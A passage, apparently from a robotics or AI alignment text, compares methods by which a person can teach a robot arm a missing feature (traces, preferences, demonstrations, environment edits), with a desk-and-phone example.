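| Feature traces | Positions of the objects | Notice the harm, know its cause and show it with the arm |
| Extra feature from preferences | Raw measurements, such as speed and position | Prefer the safer of two runs |
| Targeted demonstrations | Every feature that matters | Demonstrate how to handle the feature the robot names |
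| Queries with an informed prior | Every feature that matters | Compare two runs |
| Environment edits | The objects, their types and their attributes | Notice the harm and move the right object |
| Demonstrations with instructions | Positions of the objects | Demonstrate the task and say what matters |

Targeted demonstrations, queries with an informed prior, and questions about which features are locked all need a full list of candidate features, but the person doesn't have to work out what the robot has failed to learn. Feature traces and environment edits can add a feature that nobody listed, but only after a person has noticed the harm and understood its cause. Learning an extra feature from preferences comes closest to needing neither a full list nor a diagnosis. The person doesn't have to name the harm, but they still have to see it in one of the two runs and choose the other.

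If the robot tracks the position of the phone on the desk, the owner can teach the missing feature with a few traces, or move the phone while the arm repeats its path. If it doesn't, the robot can't learn to avoid the phone with any of these methods, because it can't distinguish two desks that differ only in the phone's position. It may still register low confidence when the owner pushes the arm away for no reason it can identify, and it could then stop and ask for help.
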